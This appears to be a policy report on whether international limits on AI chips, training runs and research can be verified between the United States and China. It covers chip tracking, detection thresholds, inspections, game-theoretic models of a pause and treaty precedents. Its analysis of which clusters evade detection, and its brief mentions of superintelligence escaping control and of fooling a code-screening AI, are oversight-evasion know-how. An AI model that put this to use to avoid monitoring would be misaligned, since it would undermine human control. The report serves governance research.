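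Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR, but in November the company signed a new agreement with it. Their fear that colleagues will keep quiet is harder to test, since people may be silent because they are afraid or because they have nothing to report. OpenAI's approved list makes the problem worse. An employee who isn't on it can't raise a concern with Apollo in confidence, because Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before the conversation can continue.

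## Whether limits on chips, training and research can be verified between rivals

An American court could order OpenAI to let evaluators speak to its staff, and Congress could require such access by law. But neither the United States nor China has the legal power to force laboratories in the other country to admit inspectors. If the two countries agree on a limit, each needs some other way to check that the other keeps it.

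Graduated rules need verification as well as bans. Under a ban, each government wants evidence that its rival has no secret project. Under an international graduated regime, officials have to know how large a training run is to decide which duties apply, and they have to check whether a laboratory that promised to wait 60 days did so. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that slowing or steering AI development takes largely the same monitoring as halting it. He makes an exception for rules based mainly on legal liability or on companies' own reports, which accept much less certainty.

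Most proposed checks start from chips, because frontier training still takes thousands of them and chips are harder to copy than files. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most methods would take years of research and development, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector who can enter a data centre doesn't need a chip that reports its own location. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, including 2025 surveys by Mauricio Baker and colleagues and by Ben Harack and colleagues. Both of those surveys and Scher and Thiergart's paper include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements on and around the chips, and challenge inspections, which a host country has to accept at short notice.

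### Counting chips from factory to data centre

Few enough companies make advanced AI chips and their key components that inspectors could monitor the supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these processors use, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, states would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and update their chip registers every 90 days. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

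These records would show how much new computing power each country gets, but not what the chips compute. They would also reveal how many chips each buyer gets, information that companies and armies would rather keep secret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates a chip registry as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. China's own emerging chip industry would also have to admit inspectors, which is more of a political problem than a technical one.

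American export controls offer a chance to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists ways to check that exported chips are where they should be, from site visits to video tours that an auditor directs remotely. One of the newer ideas is to ask a buyer to send back some chips at short notice, which a buyer who has resold them can't do.

Chips already sold are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

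Even a count that covered about 95% of the chips could miss enough of them to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A thousand H100s could exceed the agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and a thousand is one in 20,000 of the world's chips. A count of existing chips is unlikely to be that accurate, so governments would also have to search places where missing chips might be.

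### Finding undeclared sites

Large data centres are easy to see from space. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs a cooling plant that would look unusual on most buildings that size. In one test described by Koopmanschap and Barten, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks much like that of an ordinary commercial building, and a cluster of 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container.

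Electricity records have the same weakness. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check each one, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Other industries also use a lot of power around the clock, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

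A country can already use its own satellites without permission, but they reveal little beyond the outside of a building. Electricity records reveal more but require the host country's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single study using public information. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the test involved sites that nobody was trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

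Scher and Thiergart would therefore put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for secret buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail first, but they don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on it, because progress may be easier elsewhere.

### How small a cluster to register

The size at which detection fails matters only in relation to what a cluster of that size can do. Sixteen H100s at full speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, sixteen of them do 6.4 × 10^15. They need

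10^22 / (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.56 million seconds,

or about 18 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins in MIRI's proposals. Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, or about five years.

The table uses the slower rate for larger clusters. The last column combines the judgements of Scher and colleagues with those of Koopmanschap and Barten, on the assumption that nobody is hiding the site.

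| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Chance of finding the site from outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Very low |
| 100 | 2.9 days | 290 days | Very low |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Uncertain |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | High |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Very high |

A legislator could set the registration threshold according to how much time inspectors need. For an unregistered cluster to need at least a year to reach the cap, registration has to begin at about 80 H100s for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, 800 for 10^25 and 80,000 for 10^27. Satellites could therefore do much of the detection under the 10^27 cap that Aguirre and Miotti propose. Under MIRI's much lower cap, governments would have to use sales records, legal reporting duties and informants to find clusters that satellites can't pick out.

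Scher and colleagues start registration above 16 chips, about a fifth of the 80 that the one-year rule requires. That margin seems sensible for enforcing the ban, since training methods will improve and some owners will run their chips more efficiently. But it doesn't enforce the monitoring threshold, because a single H100 can reach 10^22 FLOP in about 290 days. For runs just above that level, the agreement would have to rely mostly on honest reporting.

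Several small clusters can also work together. The draft agreement therefore counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, have fast enough connections or work on the same job, and it limits their combined memory as well as their speed.

### Inspecting declared sites

Once a government has declared a data centre, inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, and install cameras and seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear facilities in a similar way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* surveys methods of proving compliance, and physical inspection is the only one it rates as deployable now without qualification.

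Inspectors can confirm that the declared chips are present and haven't been moved. They can also learn a lot that the agreement doesn't cover, such as how a company connects its machines or how an army protects them. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites use more automated equipment and admit fewer foreigners. This protects secrets, but inspectors must then trust the equipment, and neither side will want to rely on a camera the other built.

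Inspectors can also confirm that chips are switched off, which takes no advanced technology and reveals very little. The draft agreement would require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't otherwise verify, which would also prevent lawful uses of those chips. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted hundreds of inspections in the first few years of the START I nuclear treaty. But AI chips, unlike missiles in silos, earn money, so companies and governments will want to keep them running.

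### Checking what a computation was

If the chips stay on, inspectors have to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. The least intrusive approach is to measure power use, memory activity and network traffic. In tests with cooperative cloud providers, classifiers using these measurements recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who wants to mislead them. Even at that accuracy, inspectors who checked 10,000 lawful jobs might face about 500 false alarms.

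Inspectors could instead limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot sends and receives only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, giving 128 chips fast links to one another but only slow links to the outside. Inspectors would need to visit the site but wouldn't have to see any code, and small changes to existing technology would probably be enough.

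This works best against very large training runs. At the rate in the table, a group of 128 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP by itself in about seven and a half months, so the limit alone can't enforce MIRI's cap. Developers are also learning to train over slower connections. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, though it isn't clear that such methods can keep up with frontier training.

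Rerunning part of the training gives much stronger evidence. As a model trains, the developer saves its weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats the training from one saved copy and checks that it produces the next. If 5% of the intervals were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 0.95^60 ≈ 0.05. The number of checks doesn't grow with the length of the run, so the method could take relatively little compute even for a large model.

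The inspector has to run the developer's code on the developer's data, and both are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Neither side would want to hand these to a computer the other controls, so the method needs a data centre both sides trust. No such data centre exists yet, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes this kind of proof as still needing research and development.

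Some researchers are trying to reduce the need for shared trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes equipment for the connection between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and it almost certainly changes if the data does. Inspectors could use a record of these codes to check later claims about what went in and out, without keeping the data itself. The work is still at the research stage, and traffic at the connection can show only part of what happens inside the clusters.

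### Mechanisms built into chips

A chip that recorded its own work could spare inspectors many visits. The simplest version reports only the chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip replies using a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the area.

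*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this method of locating chips as near-term and cites an estimate that setting up and running the several dozen servers it needs would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method reveals only a chip's rough location. But the proof depends on protecting the chip's secret key, and current chips probably don't protect it well enough against a state.

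Verifying limits by counting a chip's operations is further off. H100s already contain counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to police the owner. A more secure design puts a second processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. The second processor tracks the computation and erases its keys if somebody breaks the seal. It could confirm that a run stayed below a limit without disclosing the model or the data.

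No working prototype existed when the survey was written in April 2026. The survey cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

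An off-switch built into chips would go beyond verification. Each chip would need a licence that expires, and without a new one it would stop working or, in one proposal, slow to 1% of its normal speed. Engineers could probably build this after more research, but whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's computers. The IAEA has no such power over nuclear reactors. Some researchers suggest that several governments should have to approve each licence, an idea the survey calls speculative.

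These mechanisms don't have to be unbreakable. A state with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but defeating it on thousands would be impractical. As with nuclear seals, it may be enough for tampering to leave marks an inspector can find. The greater worry is that a state could compromise a whole production run at the factory, before any seal is in place.

### Interviews and protected whistleblowers

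Somebody has to buy, install and program the chips in a secret project, and any of those people may report it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) counts whistleblowers among the most useful sources of evidence and among the easiest to start using. He suggests anonymous channels, large rewards and asylum for informants' families. One model for the rewards is the American securities regulator's program, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

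Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at chemical plants. An official from the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the foreign inspectors, but this would also discourage researchers from reporting that their own government is breaking the agreement. Interviews can also expose trade or military secrets, although inspectors can limit their questions more easily than they can limit what they see inside a building.

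A large secret project is much more likely than a small one to have an informant. Suppose each person involved has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is about 87% with 200 people (1 − 0.99^200) and about 18% with 20. AI systems that do most of the research would reduce the number of human witnesses, so informants could become a less reliable check just as secret projects become more dangerous.

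### How efficiency gains weaken a fixed cap

Even perfect inspection of computation would protect people for only a limited time if training methods kept improving. Let g be the factor by which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls each year. A model that takes C operations today will fit under a cap K after

t = log(C/K) / log(g) years.

If a model takes C = 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, and the cap K is 10^24 FLOP, then C/K is 500. Barnett reports estimates of g from 3 to 60, and the table adds 6 as an intermediate value. The table also shows when sixteen H100s could train the model within a year, using about 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

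| Yearly efficiency gain | Fits under a cap of 10^24 FLOP | Fits on sixteen H100s in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 5.7 years | 7.1 years |
| 6 times | 3.5 years | 4.4 years |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 1.9 years |

These estimates assume that research continues at the same rate, with no ban to slow it, and that a single efficiency figure applies to models of every size. Scher cites evidence that some of the most important past improvements have a different effect in large training runs than in small ones, so a gain measured at the frontier may not carry over to a cluster of sixteen chips. The dates for small clusters are therefore less certain than those for large ones.

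The estimates still differ enough to change the policy. If efficiency triples each year, a government that agreed to a cap today would have several years to build better checks, but if it improves sixtyfold each year, the cap would stop working before most of the chip mechanisms described above were ready. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START I on and off for nine years. Even at the lowest estimate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 3^9, or nearly 20,000, in that time.

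Officials could lower the cap each year to keep pace, but they would have to lower the registration threshold with it. If the cap fell by two-thirds each year, the number of chips needed to reach it in a year would fall from 80 today to about 27 after one year and 9 after two. Before long, inspectors would be looking for computers that ordinary people own. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try, so their agreement restricts research as well as chips.

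### Verifying limits on research

A ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large training runs because an experiment can be small. Scher reports an analysis which found that about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, or roughly 10^21 FLOP in total. A cluster of eight H100s is half the size of the largest that could go unregistered under MIRI's agreement, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

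Engineers say that many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so researchers trying to advance the most capable models eventually need much more computation. Inspectors could therefore review the code for every large training run on declared chips. If they found a new method for building more capable models, that would be evidence of forbidden research elsewhere. The reviews would also stop a secret project from using the world's biggest data centres to finish its work.

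Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms in four groups. The first group is aimed at secret projects and includes intelligence gathering, international search warrants and sting operations. Under the second, organisations that declare themselves could have to admit permanent auditors, register their research plans and let an AI system screen their code. The system could report only suspected violations and keep the rest of the code private, although inspectors would first have to confirm that nobody had tricked it or shown it the wrong code. The third group covers checks on declared chips, such as reviewing training code. The fourth would stop the spread of algorithms and of AI systems that can do AI research.

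Verification methods vary widely in readiness. Governments could start using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies immediately. They could also require several employees from different divisions to sign statements that their company is doing no forbidden research, as American chief executives already certify their companies' accounts. Signed statements are cheap, but Scher expects them to fail against a competent opponent. Most ways of checking what chips are doing need substantial development. He also warns that governments could use several of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

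The restrictions can help even if some researchers disobey them. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level. If efficiency gains slowed in proportion, then at 10% of the effort, efficiency that would have tripled each year would instead grow by about 12% a year (a factor of 3^0.1), and the erosion that takes 5.7 years in the table would take 57. If efficiency would otherwise have grown 60-fold each year, the erosion would take 15 years instead of 1.5.

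That calculation probably overstates the effect of the restrictions. The remaining researchers might concentrate on the best ideas, in which case progress would fall by less than effort does. Scher calls his own figure speculative, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that the effect of a research ban on these rates still needs study. The estimate also concerns human researchers, but a government with a capable AI system and a secret data centre could continue the research without recruiting many scientists. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

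### Could governments lose the ability to restrain AI?

Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues that these problems give governments a reason to prepare now, even if they don't yet want to restrain AI. He describes 15 ways they could lose the option to restrain it. For example, some chips might be impossible to track or monitor, caps might stop working, dangerous models might already exist, or politics might make restraint impossible. He considers four of the 15 reversible, including states' refusal of inspections and the growing influence of AI companies. He thinks six would be difficult to reverse and five almost impossible.

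Nearly irreversible developments include better algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do much of the work of building a more dangerous successor. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still have no way to prove it to a rival, so it would have to let rivals monitor even very small clusters.

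He argues that the window is already closing, based on four trends. AI chips are spreading through smuggling and legal sales, and the number in smaller countries is growing quickly. Researchers at large companies and in small groups keep publishing better ways to train models across distant computers. Companies are racing to automate AI research, and their models are becoming more capable.

Good evidence shows where these trends are heading, but not how much time is left. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip production to stay concentrated for some years, and think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. Automation may be the most urgent of the four, given Anthropic's November announcement about its research threshold.

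Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. A sceptic can object that this reasoning would justify acting at almost any time, and that a government can't tell whether it is already too late. The objection is weaker against measures that impose little burden and are useful anyway. Barnett would have governments record the location of large chip stocks, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. He also wants the United States and China to start exchanging information about their main data centres.

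His proposal for new chips would be harder to accept. He suggests that governments could require chips to prove their location to work, because a check that owners can turn off wouldn't show that a chip is where it should be. This would make verification much easier, but it would also give whoever runs the location system some of the power over other countries' computers that an off-switch would give.

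## Whether the United States and China would agree to limits and keep them

Even perfect inspections would not give either government a reason to sign. Before accepting limits, the United States and China would each want to be better off inside the agreement than outside it, to learn of cheating early, to know that a cheater would face a response, and to have an acceptable way to withdraw. These aims conflict. More inspection gives earlier warning but costs more, which reduces the gain from joining. An easy exit makes signing less risky for a country but leaves it less sure that its rival will stay.

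Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model in November 2026 that quantifies the gain, the warning and the response. It is meant to test proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040.

### Why a pause gets harder to hold

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances both through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods from the leader. Its speed is a + δG, where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability and δ is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month.

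Diffusion fades as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to copy. If the leader stops and a stays constant, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

If copying at first contributes four times as much to the follower's progress as its own research does (δG/a = 4), the follower needs about 12 months to close a six-month lag. In that case, a leader could pause alone for about a year before losing its lead.

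A longer pause requires both countries to take part. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a full-speed race and 7% if both countries pause for two years and continue safety research. But these figures assume that the first country to finish developing its AI also ends the danger from the other's. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year joint pause is 79%, so most of the reduction in risk depends on what happens after the pause.

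Both sides keep adding chips while they wait. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, but that research speed doubles only every year because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. On these assumptions, a follower that starts cheating on the first day would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. If it starts after two years, it would need only 5.7 months, even though the visible gap between the countries is the same.

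### What monitoring has to achieve

Gan's example gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. These payoffs rank in the same order as those in the two-developer game in the first section. The payoff of 2.5 assumes a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, a value of 3 for the future if catastrophe is avoided, and a cost of 0.2 (0.9 × 3 − 0.2). If both race, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 60% and the cost rises to 0.8, which gives 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

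If a country catches its rival cheating, restarting its own programme is worth 1.0 to it and continuing to wait is worth 0.6, so its threat to restart is credible. If inspectors catch a cheater in time with probability p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, while honesty is worth 2.5. Honesty is therefore the better choice when p is above about 32%.

In this example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of going undetected. Bringing that below 10% would take six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times what either country would accept. Governments that fear a breakout more than they trust such calculations may find the cheaper 32% standard hard to accept.

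Because the time available to catch a cheater shrinks, inspectors have to work faster, and the price rises.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of cooperating after that cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0 to each country, so neither will pay for monitoring once cooperation is worth less than 1.0. In the example, this happens after month 18.9.

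Gan tries two ways to make cooperation last longer. If the countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring, without the matched safety research, extends cooperation to month 31.8. It can't last much longer in this example, because the pause is due to end after 36 months and a country that started cheating later would not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

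### How far to trust the dates

The dates come from inputs that Gan chose to fit a scenario. Nobody has observed two countries in such a pause. Several inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each one matters.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
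| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of control after a race, up from 50% | 10.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never holds |

China may be a stronger rival than the follower in the example, whose own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power. By Epoch's figures, China has more than 5% of the world's frontier chips. If the follower has about 7% of the leader's computing power and copies correspondingly less, it can make cooperation fail after month 8. The comparison is rough because neither country uses all its chips for research, but it suggests that 18.9 months may be optimistic.

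Greater danger doesn't always make the agreement stronger. Gan also ran the game with the scenario's own risks, which give a race an 80% chance of catastrophe. A government that believed this figure would rather keep waiting than resume development after catching a cheater. Its rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter cheating at the start. After about six months, safety research makes a race survivable, so the threat to resume becomes credible, and cooperation holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

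The model also leaves out false alarms and the secrets that inspections expose, both of which would make agreement harder. It assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive, although in the calibration a leader that restarts on schedule still finishes first. However, it also assumes that the stock of chips grows freely throughout the pause. If the agreement also stopped countries from adding chips, the follower's catch-up time would no longer fall.

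### When only one country slows down

The United States could adopt rules without any agreement, and Gan tests several such rules against a follower that keeps racing. One rule makes researchers use a model that is some months old, much like the waiting period Amodei proposes. It lowers the leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 68%, but raises the world's total risk from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, which lets the follower, whose systems are less safe, catch up.

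Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader devotes 5% of its computing power to capability research and 25% to safety throughout, the world's chance of catastrophe falls to 41%. This result assumes that the rival would race whatever the United States did, but it is still a reason to consider when a domestic rule would slow developers down, as well as by how much.

### How an agreement should end

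A five-year pause would last more than three years longer than Gan's example, so both governments would care a lot about the exit terms. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None set conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would end. Their exit terms mostly covered what happens when a country wants to leave early.

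Finke considers the 1991 START treaty perhaps the closest precedent. It had a 15-year term, with optional five-year extensions, and either side could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". Its successor, New START, shortened the notice to three months and the term to ten years. The United States and Russia extended New START, but Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now lapsed.

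Finke compares several conditions for raising a cap on AI training. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether the danger has passed. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments may not want to be bound by a panel that is more or less cautious than they are. Years without AI accidents are weak evidence of safety, because the cap prevents more dangerous systems from being built. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an accident on purpose.

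Finke recommends a five-year term during which a new organisation works out conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't then agree to those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired the chips to catch up.

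An exit clause may reduce cheating, since a government that can leave openly has less need to break the rules in secret. Leaving openly also does less harm to the other side, which can restart at the same time. But under Finke's terms, a country that wants to resume development can reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Supporters of a long halt would probably want the limits to continue until everyone agreed to lift them, but a government unsure about the danger would be less likely to sign on those terms.

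### What earlier arms control shows

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. In their view, the only international approach with a strong record is non-proliferation combined with norms of use, under which the powers that have a technology keep it and stop others from getting it. Supporters of an AI agreement often cite other treaties, so what the major powers gave up in each one matters.

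| Treaty | What they limited | What they still had | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Cruisers and submarines | Some parties cheated; Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Defences against long-range missiles | The missiles themselves | Lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew |
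| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | A whole class of weapons | Nuclear weapons | Still in force, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
| START (1991) | The number of nuclear weapons | Thousands of warheads | Both sides accepted inspections, and successor treaties followed |

None of these cases clearly contradicts the finding. START cut stocks of a weapon both countries already had and kept. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five powers keep their nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has signed the 2017 treaty that would prohibit them. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer worked well, but industry had substitutes and the chemicals had little military importance.

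The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty comes closest to a counterexample. As Finke points out, the United States and the Soviet Union both gave up a possible military advantage and limited future technology as well as existing systems. A working missile defence would have been enormously valuable, and nothing else could have shot down incoming missiles. But each country could still deter an attack with its own missiles, which in that sense were a substitute.

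The finding is a serious warning, but it rests on few cases, and AI may differ from the weapons involved. Most proposed agreements would let armies keep today's AI and specialised military systems, which might substitute for more powerful ones. Leaders also wanted the weapons in these cases because they expected to control them. A government convinced that superintelligence would escape its control would have little reason to want it. The precedents would be a much weaker guide if the United States and China both believed that superintelligence would destroy its owner, but neither government has said that it believes this.

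Emery‑Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to choose between non-proliferation, verified restrictions and an international monopoly, in which a single organisation controls the most advanced AI. Inspections could be less intrusive under a monopoly because nobody else could lawfully have AI near the frontier. But a monopoly would also require the United States to share its lead and China to trust a project it didn't control.

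### Threatening sabotage in place of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can restrain one another without a treaty. In its account, a country that sees a rival about to build superintelligence has a strong reason to stop the project. If the rival loses control of the superintelligence, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else.

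A country trying to stop a rival's AI project could begin with spying, then bribe or blackmail insiders to damage the model, or have hackers secretly sabotage its training. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and they think it already exists. Moving a large data centre underground wouldn't make a country safe again, because construction would take three to five times as long and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

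They reject a moratorium because armies want the capabilities it would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of secret work if neither could verify compliance. States would still have to manage the standoff by making clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, keeping data centres away from cities, and stopping terrorists and small hostile states from getting advanced chips.

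This strategy also depends on knowing what a rival is doing. A state can't sabotage a project it hasn't found, and the clusters that inspectors would miss are also hard for spies to find. Spies, unlike inspectors, don't need permission to enter, which gives deterrence an advantage. But the state also has to decide when a project has become dangerous enough to attack. METR's widely varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how uncertain that judgement can be, and a government acting on such evidence could easily strike too early or too late.

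Covert sabotage also makes a poor warning. Training runs fail for many ordinary reasons, which helps the saboteur stay hidden, but a developer that blames a software fault won't be deterred from trying again. An open attack is a clearer warning but carries a much greater risk of war between two nuclear powers. Developers can also keep copies of a model's weights in several places, so destroying a data centre may delay a project without ending it. The delay might be short if the copied model can already do much of the research.

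Sabotage may work better to enforce an agreement than to replace one. In Gan's example, a country caught cheating ends up in a race with a payoff of 1.0. If sabotage cut that payoff to zero, a 22% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating, down from 32%. Putting this into Gan's formula extends cooperation to about month 30, provided that the attack leaves the attacker no worse off and doesn't start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves argue that states will break treaties that aren't backed by force.

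### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The talks so far are about communication. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the two governments described the outcome in similar terms, although the White House called the technology "super intelligence".

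If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by mistake, for example, a channel between the two governments could help Washington convince Beijing that it was an accident. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the channel's value depends on how the two governments define an incident and who answers at each end. It would do little to reveal a secret training run, because a government that was cheating wouldn't report itself.

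In a speech before the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Shared tests could be a step towards common rules, since officials can't agree on a capability threshold until they measure capability the same way.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that the Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

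The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the two governments could disagree about which operations count as major or what involvement means. The new understanding is broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it is less firmly recorded.

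None of these measures limits how powerful a model either country may build. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that people have to be careful with it. Bessent said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Xi has spoken more warmly about safeguards, but a call for human control doesn't commit China to slowing down, and Beijing's 2025 "AI Plus" plan seeks rapid adoption of AI across the economy. Bessent also reported few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China may buy with a licence, and attributed the low demand to China's effort to build its own chips.

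Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China objected and threatened countermeasures. In Gan's model, such controls have mixed effects. If they slow China's own research by a quarter, China needs 13.5 months to catch up instead of 12, which gives the United States more time to respond to cheating. But if the controls also make the United States more likely to win a race, China gains less from a joint pause and is more tempted to cheat. The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but it would then lose part of the lead that makes it feel safe enough to negotiate.

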